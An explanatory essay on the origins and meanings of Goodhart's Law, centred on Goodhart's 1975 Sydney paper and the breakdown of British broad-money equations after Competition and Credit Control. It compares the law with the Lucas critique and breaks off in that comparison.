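# Goodhart's Law: what Charles Goodhart said in 1975, how it became a rule about proxies, and whether Norbert Wiener said it first

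## What is Goodhart's Law, and what does a reader need to know first?

Goodhart's Law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a claim about what happens to a statistic when someone tries to use it for control. It has two common wordings. The older one comes from a paper Goodhart wrote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote there that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." in an attempt at control. The bank's bibliography of its research lists that paper as the first to mention the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still uses the same wording. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

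The second wording makes a different claim from the first, though many people take it for a plain-English version. An example from Steele (1999), *What is Goodhart's Law?*, shows the difference. Couples usually buy rings some time before they marry, so ring sales in April should predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. The correlation is real, but it depends on custom. If a government that wanted fewer births restricted the sale of rings, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales would stop predicting births. The 1975 sentence describes a real regularity that fails in this way when a government tries to use it for control.

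Suppose instead that the government sets its target for births directly and counts them at the register office. According to the popular saying, the count should stop being a good measure because it has become a target. That doesn't follow from the 1975 sentence, because the government is no longer relying on a link between births and something else. Its policy may well fail, but if it does, the register will still correctly show that births have not fallen.

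Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, makes the same argument with real cases. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working, even though the campaign's target is to reduce that number. In a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies adds that Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that gave New Zealand's central bank its inflation target, so he can hardly have meant that targets are a mistake in general.

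One reader replied to that post that nobody can count smallpox cases. Officials count only the cases that someone detects or reports, and they can lower that number by testing less. The objection is fair, and it applies to births too, because parents who expect a penalty may not register a child. In those cases the saying is true, because people have corrupted the count. The ring policy, however, would fail even if every jeweller reported every sale honestly. The count of ring sales would still be accurate, but the government would have lost the relationship between two quantities, which is the subject of the 1975 sentence.

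### Goodhart and Wiener

Goodhart studied economics at Cambridge and earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1962, with a thesis on American money and banking before the First World War. He was lecturing at the London School of Economics in 1968 when the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, invited him to join it for two years. He stayed until 1985, then returned to the School, where he became a professor. In 1997 he joined the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates.

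In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that when he arrived at the Bank he was effectively the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well. This included the arguments of the monetarists, economists led by Milton Friedman who held that the growth of money governs inflation. Goodhart explained the monetarists and the Bank to each other. His colleagues saw him as almost the resident monetarist, while the monetarists outside saw him as an "unreconstructed Keynesian", a follower of the school that put government spending and taxation first. He describes the law as a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd that his public reputation rests on it.

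Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares its actual result with the intended one and uses the difference to correct itself, as a thermostat does. Wiener set out the subject in a 1948 book and wrote about its social consequences until he died in 1964, eleven years before the Sydney conference. Some passages he wrote in those years resemble Goodhart's Law, at least at first sight.

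### Money, velocity and targets

The regularity Goodhart had in mind was a relationship between the amount of money in a country and the income of its people. Money is hard to count. In *The importance of money* (1970), Goodhart and Crockett defined it as whatever serves as a medium of exchange, but added that this definition gives no clear dividing line in practice. Cash qualifies, and so does a current account on which the holder can write cheques. A savings deposit is less clear, since its owner cannot pay a shopkeeper with it directly but can often turn it into cash within days.

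Statisticians deal with this by drawing the line in several places, and each resulting total is called a monetary aggregate. M1, or narrow money, consists of cash and current accounts. M3, or broad money, also includes deposits that pay interest, and £M3 is the part of M3 held in sterling. The choice of aggregate matters because they can move differently. If a saver shifts £1,000 from a current account to a savings deposit, M1 falls by £1,000 and M3 does not change.

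Economists use "the demand for money" to mean how much of their wealth people choose to hold as money rather than as bonds or other assets. People hold more money when their incomes or prices rise, because they make larger payments. They hold less when bonds pay higher interest, because holding cash means giving up that interest. To estimate a demand-for-money equation, an economist uses past records of money, incomes, prices and interest rates to work out how much money holdings have changed when each of the others changed. The equation is therefore a statistical regularity in Goodhart's sense.

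Velocity describes the same behaviour from the other side. It is a country's income over a year divided by its stock of money, or roughly the number of times that each pound turns into somebody's income during the year. The usual way to write this is

MV = PY

where M is the stock of money, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services that the country produces. The product PY is nominal income, which means income in current pounds with no correction for inflation. An article from the IEA (2017), a London think tank, gives the variant MV = PT, in which T is the volume of transactions.

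A country with £100bn of money and a velocity of 3 has a nominal income of £300bn. If velocity falls to 2.5 and the amount of money stays the same, nominal income falls to £250bn. To return income to £300bn at that velocity, the country would need £120bn of money.

The equation cannot be wrong, because V is defined as whatever number makes the two sides equal. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict anything without a claim about how velocity behaves. At a velocity of 3, people hold about 33p of money for each pound of annual income, and at 2.5 they hold 40p. Predicting velocity therefore amounts to predicting the demand for money. If that demand is predictable, a government that controls M can have a fair idea of what will happen to PY.

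British velocity was fairly steady in the 1960s, which gave some ground for confidence. In a written answer in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament, the Treasury minister Jack Diamond put national income in 1969 at £45,651 million and the average stock of money at £15,733 million, which makes velocity 2.90. His figures for the previous five years ran 2.91, 2.94, 2.93, 2.91 and 2.84. Even these small differences matter, because with the money stock of 1969, the gap between 2.84 and 2.94 amounts to nearly £1.6 billion of income, or more than 3 per cent of the total. Diamond was answering Robert Sheldon, a Member of Parliament who had remarked six days earlier, also in Hansard (1970), that the theory behind the government's credit policy rested on a steady velocity. Sheldon had asked then what research was under way, and the Chancellor, Roy Jenkins, had replied that he had no forecast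 to make about velocity.

Sheldon's question mattered because governments were starting to set targets for the money supply. A government's final aims are the things it wants for their own sake, such as low inflation and high employment. A central bank can't set these directly, but it can change interest rates, which affect how much people borrow and how much money they hold, and watch the monetary aggregates for signs of what is coming. An intermediate target is a quantity between the instrument, such as interest rates, and the final aim. *Setting monetary objectives* (Fforde, 1982), a paper by a Bank of England adviser, calls the money supply the intermediate target and prices, output and employment the ultimate objectives. In his encyclopedia entry on the law, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart writes that central banks took up monetary targets in the early 1970s because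 money seemed "potentially manageable".

The arrangement works only while the link between the target and the aim holds. Suppose that the central bank in the example above wants an income of £300bn and holds money at £100bn to get it. If velocity falls to 2.5, the bank hits its target exactly but misses its aim by £50bn, even though it has measured money correctly. In *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, the economist Scott Sumner explains the law as a breakdown in the relationship between an intermediate target and the policy goal once a central bank adopts that target. Velocity can change for many reasons, though, and the 1975 sentence applies only when the attempt at control has caused the change.

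### Goal, proxy and optimisation

Writers outside economics usually describe the same situation with the words goal and proxy. The goal is what someone wants, and the proxy is a quantity they can measure and use in its place. In the wedding example, the goal is fewer births and the proxy is ring sales. For a central bank with a monetary target, the goal is low inflation and the proxy is the growth of a monetary aggregate. People need no proxy when they can measure the goal itself and act on it, as with the room and its thermostat.

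Optimising means searching the available options for those that score highest on some quantity. An employer who wants good programmers cannot see ability directly, so she gives applicants a test and uses the score as a proxy. If she turns away only the bottom tenth, she is optimising gently. If she takes only the top scorer out of ten thousand, she is optimising hard, and the result depends heavily on whether the test still tracks ability among people with extreme scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a simple model of this kind, in which each possible state of the world has a value for the goal and a value for the proxy. A decision-maker who lacks full knowledge of the goal picks a cut-off on the proxy and allows only the states that reach it. Raising the cut-off means optimising harder. Evolution also selects in this way, as does a computer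 program that searches for high scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant use these terms to define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. Similar language is common among researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One post in that field, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, gives as the standard definition that a proxy under optimisation pressure "will cease to be a good proxy". This general claim, the proxy principle, is a third version of the law. It is worded like the popular saying but replaces "measure" with "proxy". A proxy is always a proxy for something, so this version restores the second quantity, which the saying had dropped. In that respect it is closer to what Goodhart wrote in 1975, although it covers far more than economic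 policy.

### Who said it first?

All three versions are called Goodhart's Law, often within a single article. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that interpretation has stretched the law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means". This ambiguity does little harm in most conversations, but it becomes a serious problem when someone asks whether Goodhart stated the law first, because an earlier text can contain the idea behind one version and have little to do with the others.

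Whether Wiener stated Goodhart's law before Goodhart depends on which version of the law is meant, since he may have anticipated one and missed another. An old complaint that clerks will doctor any figure their pay depends on would anticipate the measure-and-target saying fairly well, but it would have little bearing on the 1975 sentence, because it concerns the honesty of a single count. A folk tale about a wish that is granted literally and ruins the person who made it is closer to the proxy principle, but it doesn't anticipate the 1975 sentence either, because nobody in the tale has studied any data. To anticipate that sentence, an earlier author would have to describe a regularity in past observations, an attempt to use it for control, and a breakdown caused by the attempt.

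## What had happened to British money before Goodhart spoke?

The regularity behind the 1975 sentence came out of the Bank of England's Economic Section. Goodhart (1984) recalls in *Bank of England Studies of the Demand-for-Money Function* that much of the Bank's statistical work between 1969 and 1974 concentrated on the demand for money. Three papers in the Bank's quarterly bulletin were specifically about it. The first, in 1970, estimated the equations, and the second, in 1972, recommended them as a guide for policy. By the time the third appeared in 1974, the equation for broad money had gone badly wrong.

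### The equations of 1970

Goodhart and Crockett examined a dispute about what people do when they have more money than they need. Keynesians expected them to buy other financial assets, so extra money would lower interest rates a little and have little effect on spending. Monetarists expected them to buy goods as well, so spending would rise nearly in proportion. The relevant evidence was how much money holdings responded to interest rates. If people move a lot of money into other assets when those assets pay slightly more, the assets are close substitutes for money, and controlling the quantity of money achieves little.

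Economists measure this response as an elasticity. At an elasticity of −1, a rise in the interest rate by a tenth, say from 4 to 4.4 per cent, goes with a fall in money holdings of a tenth, then £1,500 million. At −0.1, the fall is £150 million. Most earlier studies, largely American, had found values between these two.

For Britain, Goodhart and Crockett used quarterly figures running from 1955 to 1969 for M1, but only from 1963 for M3, which gave them just 26 observations. Their simplest equation explained money by income and one interest rate in the same quarter. It fitted closely and made little sense: in four of its six versions, people appeared to hold more money when interest rates rose. They therefore allowed people time to adjust, and estimated

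log Mₜ = c + ba₁ log Yₜ + ba₂ log(1 + rₜ) + (1 − b) log Mₜ₋₁

where M is money, Y is income in current pounds, r is an interest rate and c is a constant. The coefficient b is the share of the gap between actual and desired money that people close in one quarter, while a₁ and a₂ measure the full long-run responses.

In the equation for M3 with a short-term interest rate, the coefficient was 0.24 on income and 0.83 on the previous quarter's money. So b was 0.17, and a 1 per cent rise in income raised M3 by about a quarter of 1 per cent at once and by roughly 1.4 per cent in the long run. The long-run interest elasticity was −0.21 for M3 and −1.05 for M1. The standard error of the M3 equation, a measure of its typical error, was 0.9 per cent.

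That looks precise because money and income had both risen steadily for years, and any two rising series will fit each other well. When Goodhart and Crockett replaced the levels with changes from quarter to quarter, their equations explained 22 per cent of the variation at best, so the regularity was fairly modest even before anybody tried to use it for policy. They described the link between money and interest rates as "neither particularly strong nor stable". After reviewing the evidence, they concluded that the demand for money was more predictable than British officials had supposed in the 1950s, though probably not predictable enough to serve as an instrument of short-term policy.

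### A warning five years early

The Bank's own policy also helped keep velocity steady. During these years the Bank had tried to hold interest rates steady. When incomes rose, people sold government bonds to get the extra money they needed. The Bank bought many of those bonds to stop interest rates from rising too far, and in doing so created new money, which helped the money supply keep pace with income. The steady velocity is therefore weak evidence of what velocity would do if the Bank fixed the quantity of money and let interest rates move freely.

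Goodhart and Crockett drew this conclusion themselves. They wrote that past statistical relationships had depended on the policy of the time, and that if that policy changed there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". They applied the point to velocity in the next sentence, and a few pages later they repeated that an abrupt change in the "rules of the game" might end the old regularities.

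Steele quotes the first of these remarks to explain what Goodhart's Law means, and attributes it to Goodhart without saying where he wrote it. It appears word for word on page 176 of the 1970 study. According to a note at the head of the study, the work was largely Goodhart's, and Crockett helped particularly with the appendices. The remark is in the main text, so Goodhart very probably wrote it himself, five years before he stated the law at the Sydney conference.

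An appendix comes even closer to the 1975 sentence. It points out that the equations covered years when the authorities had made little attempt to control the quantity of money, and that the relationship might be less predictable once they used it more actively. But both passages say only that the regularity may not last, whereas the 1975 sentence says that it will tend to collapse.

The Bank's Governor, Leslie O'Brien, said much the same in public in a December 1970 lecture, which appeared as the Bank of England's *Monetary management in the United Kingdom* (1970). He said the authorities had broadly supplied whatever money people wanted as incomes rose, so no one could tell from the statistics of those years what a radically different policy would do. He added that the Bank treated the monetary aggregates as guidelines, not targets.

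### Price's recommendation

The tone had changed fifteen months later, when Price (1972), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, extended the work with data up to the end of 1970. Price estimated separate equations for persons, who held about 65 per cent of M3, and for companies, who held about 25 per cent. Persons closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the money they held and the money they wanted to hold in a quarter, and responded to the yield on long-term government bonds. Companies adjusted faster and responded to short-term rates. Price concluded that such equations explained the past accurately enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

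He intended the equation to show which combinations of money stock and interest rate the public will accept at the current level of incomes. The authorities can choose any of these combinations, but if they choose the money stock they must take the interest rate that goes with it. An official who trusts the equation can also use it in reverse to estimate national income, since figures for money and interest rates arrive months before reliable figures for income.

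Price's own results gave some reason for caution. One version of his M1 equation implied that a 1 per cent rise in prices would eventually raise money holdings by 17 per cent, and his equation for companies changed noticeably when he used different years. He also acknowledged that the Bank's dealings in bonds had affected the figures, so his estimates were not strictly estimates of demand alone. The larger problem was timing. His data stopped in 1970, and the Bank changed the rules in September 1971, before his paper came out in March 1972.

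### Competition and Credit Control

The Bank of England's *Competition and credit control*, a consultative paper issued on 14 May 1971, gave its name to the reform that followed. Two restrictions had shaped British banking until then. For most of the period since 1965, the authorities had set ceilings on bank lending. The clearing banks, the big high-street banks that handled most cheques, also ran a cartel with official approval. They all paid depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank of England's own lending rate, and they agreed minimum rates for loans.

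The reform abolished both the ceilings and the cartel. It replaced the clearing banks' old cash and liquidity rules with a requirement that every bank hold specified liquid assets worth at least 12½ per cent of its sterling deposits. The Bank could still require banks to lodge Special Deposits with it, but it planned to restrain lending mainly through interest rates. It also stopped buying government bonds on request, except those within a year of repayment. This ended part of a practice that, according to Goodhart and Crockett, had helped to keep money in step with income.

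Banks were now free to bid for large deposits, and they began to do so. Suppose a company has lent £1 million to a local authority at 7 per cent because banks in the cartel pay only 5 per cent on deposits. Once the cartel has gone, a bank offers the company 7¼ per cent. The company moves its £1 million to the bank, which lends the same sum to the local authority. M3 has grown by £1 million, although nobody is earning or spending any more. M1, which leaves out such deposits, has not changed.

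M3 also grew when deposit rates rose above the rate at which the best companies could borrow. A company could then draw £1 million on its overdraft at 10 per cent, deposit it with a bank at 11 per cent, and make £10,000 a year. Each such deposit added to M3, and bankers called the practice round-tripping, or the merry-go-round.

Goodhart had foreseen part of this. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014), a memoir based partly on the Bank's files, reproduces his internal advice of February 1971. He wrote that if the Bank kept watching M3 after the reform, it would be "misled after the structural change by substitution effects" of large and uncertain size, and that it should concentrate on M1. The paper the Bank sent to the Treasury included a much weaker version of this suggestion.

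That paper also relied on a result from the 1970 research. Goodhart and Crockett had found that imposing lending ceilings had no statistically significant effect on M3, so the Bank asked why removing them should have one. Goodhart now says this might have been right if the cartel had not ended at the same time. Officials had used a finding from the cartel years to predict the effects of a policy that abolished the cartel, which is the error Goodhart and Crockett had warned against in 1970.

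He had not foreseen how far banks would narrow the gap between their lending and deposit rates as they competed for business. The cartel had held that gap constant throughout the period covered by the data, and without variation, no equation could have measured its effect.

### Hacche's test

Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank paper with the same main title as Price's, measured how far money had departed from its earlier pattern after the reform. He estimated new equations on data from the end of 1963 to September 1971, just before the reform took effect, and used them to forecast the ten quarters from October 1971 to March 1974. The four equations covered M1, the whole of M3, and the parts of M3 held by persons and by companies. Each explained money by real income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's money. He used changes rather than levels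 because series that rise together can look more closely related than they are.

The test was lenient because Hacche supplied the actual income, prices and interest rates for every quarter, along with the actual money stock of the quarter before, so an error in one quarter could not feed into the next. If nothing had changed, about 95 per cent of the errors should have been smaller than twice the equation's standard error.

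| Equation | Standard error | Forecasts, October 1971 to March 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1.35% | Two errors in ten above twice the standard error |
| M3 held by persons | 0.78% | One such error in the first six quarters, then growing underprediction |
| M3 held by companies | 2.06% | Too low in nine quarters, with one error above 11% |
| All M3 | 0.95% | Too low in nine quarters, in eight of them by more than twice the standard error |

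The M1 equation performed reasonably well, but the equations for total M3 and for companies' holdings plainly failed. In the third quarter of 1973 companies held over 11 per cent more money than their equation predicted, an error more than five times its standard error. From September 1971 to March 1974 M1 grew by about 20 per cent, M3 by about 75 per cent, and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100 per cent.

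The relationship between income and money had not been very firmly established even before the 1971 reform, however. Hacche's equation, estimated entirely on pre-reform data, implied that a 1 per cent rise in real income eventually raised M3 by 0.45 per cent. Price's estimates for much the same years had been 1.8 and 2.5 per cent, depending on the interest rate used. The main coefficient thus differed by a factor of four or five between colleagues in the same office, although the three Bank studies used somewhat different data and methods.

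### Why the M3 equation failed

Hacche blamed the change in regulation. The pattern of errors supports him, since they were largest where the new interest-bearing deposits mattered most and slight in M1, which excluded them. He could also point to the growth in certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for large deposits, which the clearing banks first issued in their own names after the reform. The amount held outside the banking system rose from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. In Canada, where a 1967 law had ended a similar cartel, the monetary aggregates had behaved in much the same way.

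Hacche then tested the explanation directly by extending the data to the end of 1972 and adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971 onwards. Without that rate, the M3 equation now gave absurd results, with an adjustment process that never settled down. With it, the equation fitted well, and only one of its forecast errors over the next five quarters was significant. This evidence is decent but not decisive, because only five quarters of data came from after the reform, and Hacche had tried four versions of the new variable and chosen one partly by how well it forecast, which makes the forecasts a weaker test. He thought it too early to say how the demand for M3 would behave in future.

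Taylor's later paper, *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, estimates an equation for £M3 over 1964 to 1985. The equation shows no sign of instability due to Competition and Credit Control and forecasts the last twenty quarters of that period well. Its main novelty is that it includes the interest rate on new, high-interest cheque accounts. If Taylor is right, the demand for money may have been steady all along, and the equations of the early 1970s failed because they left out the interest paid on money itself. However, an official in 1971 could hardly have used such an equation, because the events it needed to explain had not happened yet.

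Hacche reports, but rejects, a different explanation that the economists M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis published in *The Banker* in March 1974. They argued that in 1972 and 1973 there was more money than people wanted to hold. If so, the equation could have correctly described how much money people wanted and still have forecast less money than there was.

Hacche asked why no such excess had shown up in M1 or in persons' holdings during 1972, and why companies with unwanted money had been so keen to borrow and so slow to invest. He also doubted that an excess could have arisen, since the Bank influenced the money stock through interest rates rather than controlling it directly. The objection about M1 is weaker than it looks, because a company with too much in its current account can move the surplus into an interest-bearing deposit, which counts in M3 but not in M1. The objection about borrowing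 is stronger, and round-tripping would readily explain why companies borrowed and held deposits at the same time.

The dispute continued for decades. Congdon (2016) still attributes the boom of the early 1970s to excessive growth of broad money. British inflation later peaked at over 25 per cent, which is consistent with an excess of money, but oil prices and wage indexation were also pushing it up. The forecast errors alone cannot show whether Hacche or his opponents were right, because both explanations imply that the equation would underpredict M3.

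The shocks of 1973 and 1974 came too late to cause the M3 equation's first errors. Oil prices jumped in the autumn of 1973, and short-time working disrupted industry early in 1974, but the equation had been making significant errors since the last quarter of 1971. The shocks may have made later errors worse. They might also be connected to the errors in the equation for persons' holdings, which began only in the spring of 1973, a delay that Hacche found hard to fit into his own account.

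The remaining explanation, which the 1975 sentence would suggest, is that the relationship failed because the authorities were using it for control. The figures cannot separate this from the change in regulation, because the Bank freed the banks and adopted a new method of control in the same month. But the authorities seem to have made little effort to hold M3 down in 1972 and 1973, when the equation's errors were largest. The government was pursuing rapid growth and was reluctant to raise interest rates, and Britain published no monetary target until 1976.

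One piece of evidence on the other side is Goodhart's account of Special Deposits, an instrument meant to restrain credit that he says helped to inflate M3. When the Bank called for them to drain funds from the banks, the banks bid harder for deposits. Deposit rates rose towards lending rates, which made round-tripping more profitable. This fits the 1975 sentence well, but it was only one influence among several, and Hacche's equations do not isolate it.

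Pressure on M3 itself began only at the end of 1973. In November the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates, and the Governor's office asked Goodhart to find a way. His answer became the corset, a scheme that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Goodhart expected borrowers to find credit elsewhere, and told the Governors that controls of this kind would have "mainly a cosmetic effect". In the first quarter of 1974, with the corset in place, M3 growth slowed sharply, and Hacche's original equation predicted too much M3 for the first time.

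## What did Goodhart claim in 1975, and how does it differ from the Lucas critique?

Goodhart discussed these troubles at the Sydney conference in July 1975, about a year and a half after the corset was introduced. The other invited visitors were two prominent American economists, James Tobin and Richard Cooper. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings in 1976, in two volumes containing seven revised conference papers and two additional ones. Goodhart wrote two of the nine: *Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street*, named after the Bank of England's address, and *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*.

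### The paper and its reprints

Later writers disagree about which of the two papers contains the law. A blog post, *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), cites *Monetary Relationships*, though its writer took the sentence second-hand from a 2003 book chapter by the economists Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen. Central Banking's magazine profile, *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, and the Reserve Bank's bibliography both place it in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

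The reprints support the Reserve Bank. In his memoir, Goodhart traces the law to page 96 of *Monetary Theory and Practice*, his 1984 collected papers. That page is in the chapter that reprints *Problems of Monetary Management*. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, noted that the Bank of England's old web page about Goodhart gave the same reference. A 1981 reprint, in a volume edited by Anthony Courakis, begins on page 111 and has the sentence on page 116. *Problems of Monetary Management* is therefore the paper to cite. Goodhart may have repeated the joke in his other paper, which would explain the rival citation.

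*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) is a study of what followed the reform of 1971. Goodhart begins by recalling the authorities' new approach and calls the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". He wanted to use recent British events to illustrate general themes that might matter in several countries. His notes refer to the British demand-for-money studies, work on how large firms hold money, an article by Tobin on banks as creators of money, and Artis and Lewis's argument that there had been too much money rather than a faulty equation. Some notes cite articles from 1976 and 1980, so he must have updated them for the reprint.

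Goodhart mentioned the law in passing. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* quotes the sentence from Chrystal and Mizen. It began "Ignoring Goodhart's law", and the famous words followed as an explanation of what that law was. The quoted words could mean that Goodhart was setting the law aside for the sake of argument, or that he was describing people who had disregarded it. He remembers the remark differently in his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law*, as a comment that the breakdown of the money equations "accorded with" the law. On both accounts he mentioned the law as if it were already well known under his own name, presumably as a joke.

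His descriptions of the remark vary too. He calls it a footnote in the memoir, a comment at a conference in the encyclopedia entry, and "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. In the memoir he also misquotes himself, writing that whenever "a government seeks to rely on" a regularity for control, it "will collapse". The 1975 sentence is less certain, with "will tend to collapse", and doesn't specify who applies the pressure.

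### What Goodhart had observed

Goodhart's fullest account of where the law came from is his entry *Goodhart's law*, originally published in the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* (second edition, 2025, pages 224–225). He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "just some limited empirical observation".

By this account, Goodhart had noticed that each country that adopted a monetary target tended to choose the aggregate that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. He would have expected some deterioration after the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property crash of 1973 and 1974, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. He adds a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave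 the monetary targets; rather they left us."

When Goodhart spoke in Sydney in July 1975, published monetary targets had been in force too briefly for anyone to show that an equation had broken down, let alone that a target was responsible. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, a history by an economist who had worked under Goodhart at the Bank, records when each country began to publish targets. West Germany was first, in late 1974. The United States, Switzerland and Canada followed in 1975, and Britain announced its first target, for M3, in July 1976. The oldest target was therefore well under a year old when Goodhart spoke. Hacche had ten quarters of forecast errors with which to judge the British equation, whereas a German economist in July 1975 would have had two or three. Bouey's remark does not help either, because he was looking back on Canada's decision to give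 up a target it had only adopted in 1975.

The memoir, which is older, has a version that does fit. In it, Goodhart writes that the equations misbehaved in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate the central bank had chosen as its "preferred monetary indicator". Central banks had watched particular aggregates for years before they published targets, so this could well have been true by 1975. But it is weaker evidence for the law, because watching an indicator puts no pressure on it, and the British authorities put little pressure on M3 until the end of 1973. Goodhart had seen favoured aggregates fail, but it was his interpretation that pressure for control had caused the failures.

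Favoured aggregates could fail worst for a purely statistical reason. If three aggregates are equally good guides to income, but luck has made one look better over the past ten years, a central bank that chooses by past record will choose the lucky one. When that luck ends, its record will deteriorate more than those of the other two, even if the bank only observes it.

That explanation works only if central banks chose their targets by past record, as the encyclopedia entry assumes, and in Britain they apparently did not. According to the memoir, the Bank preferred £M3 largely because officials could break its growth down into sources such as government borrowing and bank lending. Hotson writes that when the targets came in, everyone involved knew that no statistical model of M3 was good enough for policy. In 1977 two of the Bank's economists, Richard Coghlan and Lesley Smith, reported internally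 that they had found "no obvious simple, single equation" for it, while Coghlan's work on M1 showed a reasonably stable relationship. A government that chose its target by statistical record would have chosen M1. The likelier explanation in Britain is that the favoured aggregate was also the one that included the interest-bearing deposits that banks began to compete for in 1971.

Officials had already used a money equation for control at least once, in the late 1960s, when Britain borrowed from the International Monetary Fund. Goodhart describes the Fund's standard method in the memoir. Its economists agreed a forecast of output and prices with the government and used a demand-for-money equation to work out how much money the country would need. After allowing for money coming in from abroad, they set a ceiling on the growth of domestic credit, which the country had to respect each quarter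 to receive the next instalment of its loan. Goodhart's first job at the Bank was to explain this method to colleagues and outsiders, and he does not report that the equation became less reliable when used this way. This is a weak counter-example, since the ceilings applied to credit and not to the money stock itself, but it is one of the few earlier cases in which anyone relied on such an equation for control.

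### The sentence in four parts

The evidence for the 1975 sentence was thin, but the claim itself is quite definite. It has four elements:

1. Someone has observed a relationship between quantities in past data.
2. Someone uses that relationship for control.
3. The relationship weakens.
4. It weakens because of that use.

Goodhart stated the first three almost explicitly. The fourth depends on reading "once" causally. Strictly, the word gives only the order of events, but without a causal reading the sentence would mean little more than that old statistics go out of date.

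Steele's wedding-ring example satisfies all four elements, since the government's restrictions make ring sales stop predicting weddings. If rings went out of fashion instead, the correlation would also fail, but this would not be a case of Goodhart's Law because nobody had used the correlation for control. If the restrictions and the change in fashion came in the same year, nobody could tell from the sales figures which event broke the correlation. Britain was in much the same position after 1971. The record of M3 clearly satisfies the first and third elements, but it does not clearly satisfy the second or fourth.

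Goodhart's claim applies to "any" observed regularity, but the regularity only "tends" to collapse. A regularity that survives years of use is therefore evidence against the law but does not refute it. Goodhart also did not say how much pressure causes the collapse or how quickly it follows.

Goodhart also did not specify the mechanism. McIntyre quotes an explanation from *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a British reference book, whose 1990–91 edition attributed the law to the ease with which financial institutions can "devise new types of financial assets". This explains the case of money well, since a bank that faces a limit on one kind of deposit can offer customers another kind. It doesn't apply to wedding rings. Ring sales predicted weddings because both followed from a couple's decision to marry, and a restriction on rings does not change that decision. The 1975 sentence covers both cases without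 distinguishing between them.

Goodhart's 1975 sentence also applies when nobody cheats. The couples who marry without rings are not deceiving the government, and they may never have heard of its policy on births. A bank that relabels its deposits to escape a limit is closer to cheating, but the old relationship weakens in both cases.

Goodhart predicted that the government would lose a useful statistical relationship. Whether it also ends up further from its goal depends on the case. If couples marry and have children as before, the government gains nothing from restricting the sale of rings, but births do not go up.

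### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the year Goodhart's paper appeared in print, the American economist Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a far more systematic argument about what happens to estimated relationships when policy changes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from its present state, policy variables such as taxes, and random shocks, using coefficients estimated from past data. An economist compares two policies by running the model once with each. This comparison is valid only if the coefficients would be the same under both policies.

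Lucas argued that a model's coefficients generally would not stay the same under a new policy. The coefficients summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect. A new policy changes what will happen, so sensible people change their expectations and their behaviour. An economist who keeps the old coefficients is assuming that people will still expect the old policy.

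Lucas made clear that his concern was the difference between the economy's true structure before a policy change and its true structure afterwards, not poor estimation. A model could therefore forecast very well while policy stayed the same and still be useless for choosing a new policy.

His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Its logic survives in a simpler form with money growth in place of inflation. Suppose that output depends only on surprises:

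y(t) = a[m(t) − mᵉ(t)]

Here y is the amount by which output exceeds its normal level, m is money growth measured from its usual rate, and mᵉ is the money growth that people expected. Money growth that people expect has no effect on output, because they have already allowed for it in their prices and wages. Suppose also that policy has followed the rule

m(t) = ρm(t−1) + e(t)

where ρ is the share of one period's money growth that carries over into the next, and e is a random change that nobody can predict. People who have learned the rule expect money growth of ρm(t−1). Putting that into the first equation gives

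y(t) = a·m(t) − aρ·m(t−1)

An economist can estimate this last equation from past figures without knowing anything about expectations, and it will fit perfectly. If a is 0.5 and ρ is 0.8, the coefficients will be 0.5 on current money growth and −0.4 on the previous period's. But the second coefficient contains ρ, which describes the central bank's behaviour.

If the government holds m at 10 permanently, the estimated equation predicts that output will settle at 5 − 4 = 1 above normal. That would be correct if people kept using the old rule and underestimated m in every period, expecting 8 and getting 10. Once they notice and expect 10, the surprise disappears and output returns to normal (y = 0).

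The size of the false promise depends on the policy that was in force when the economist collected the data:

| ρ in the old policy | Estimated equation | Predicted y with m held at 10 | Actual y once people expect 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | y = 0.5m(t) − 0.4m(t−1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | y = 0.5m(t) − 0.25m(t−1) | 2.5 | 0 |
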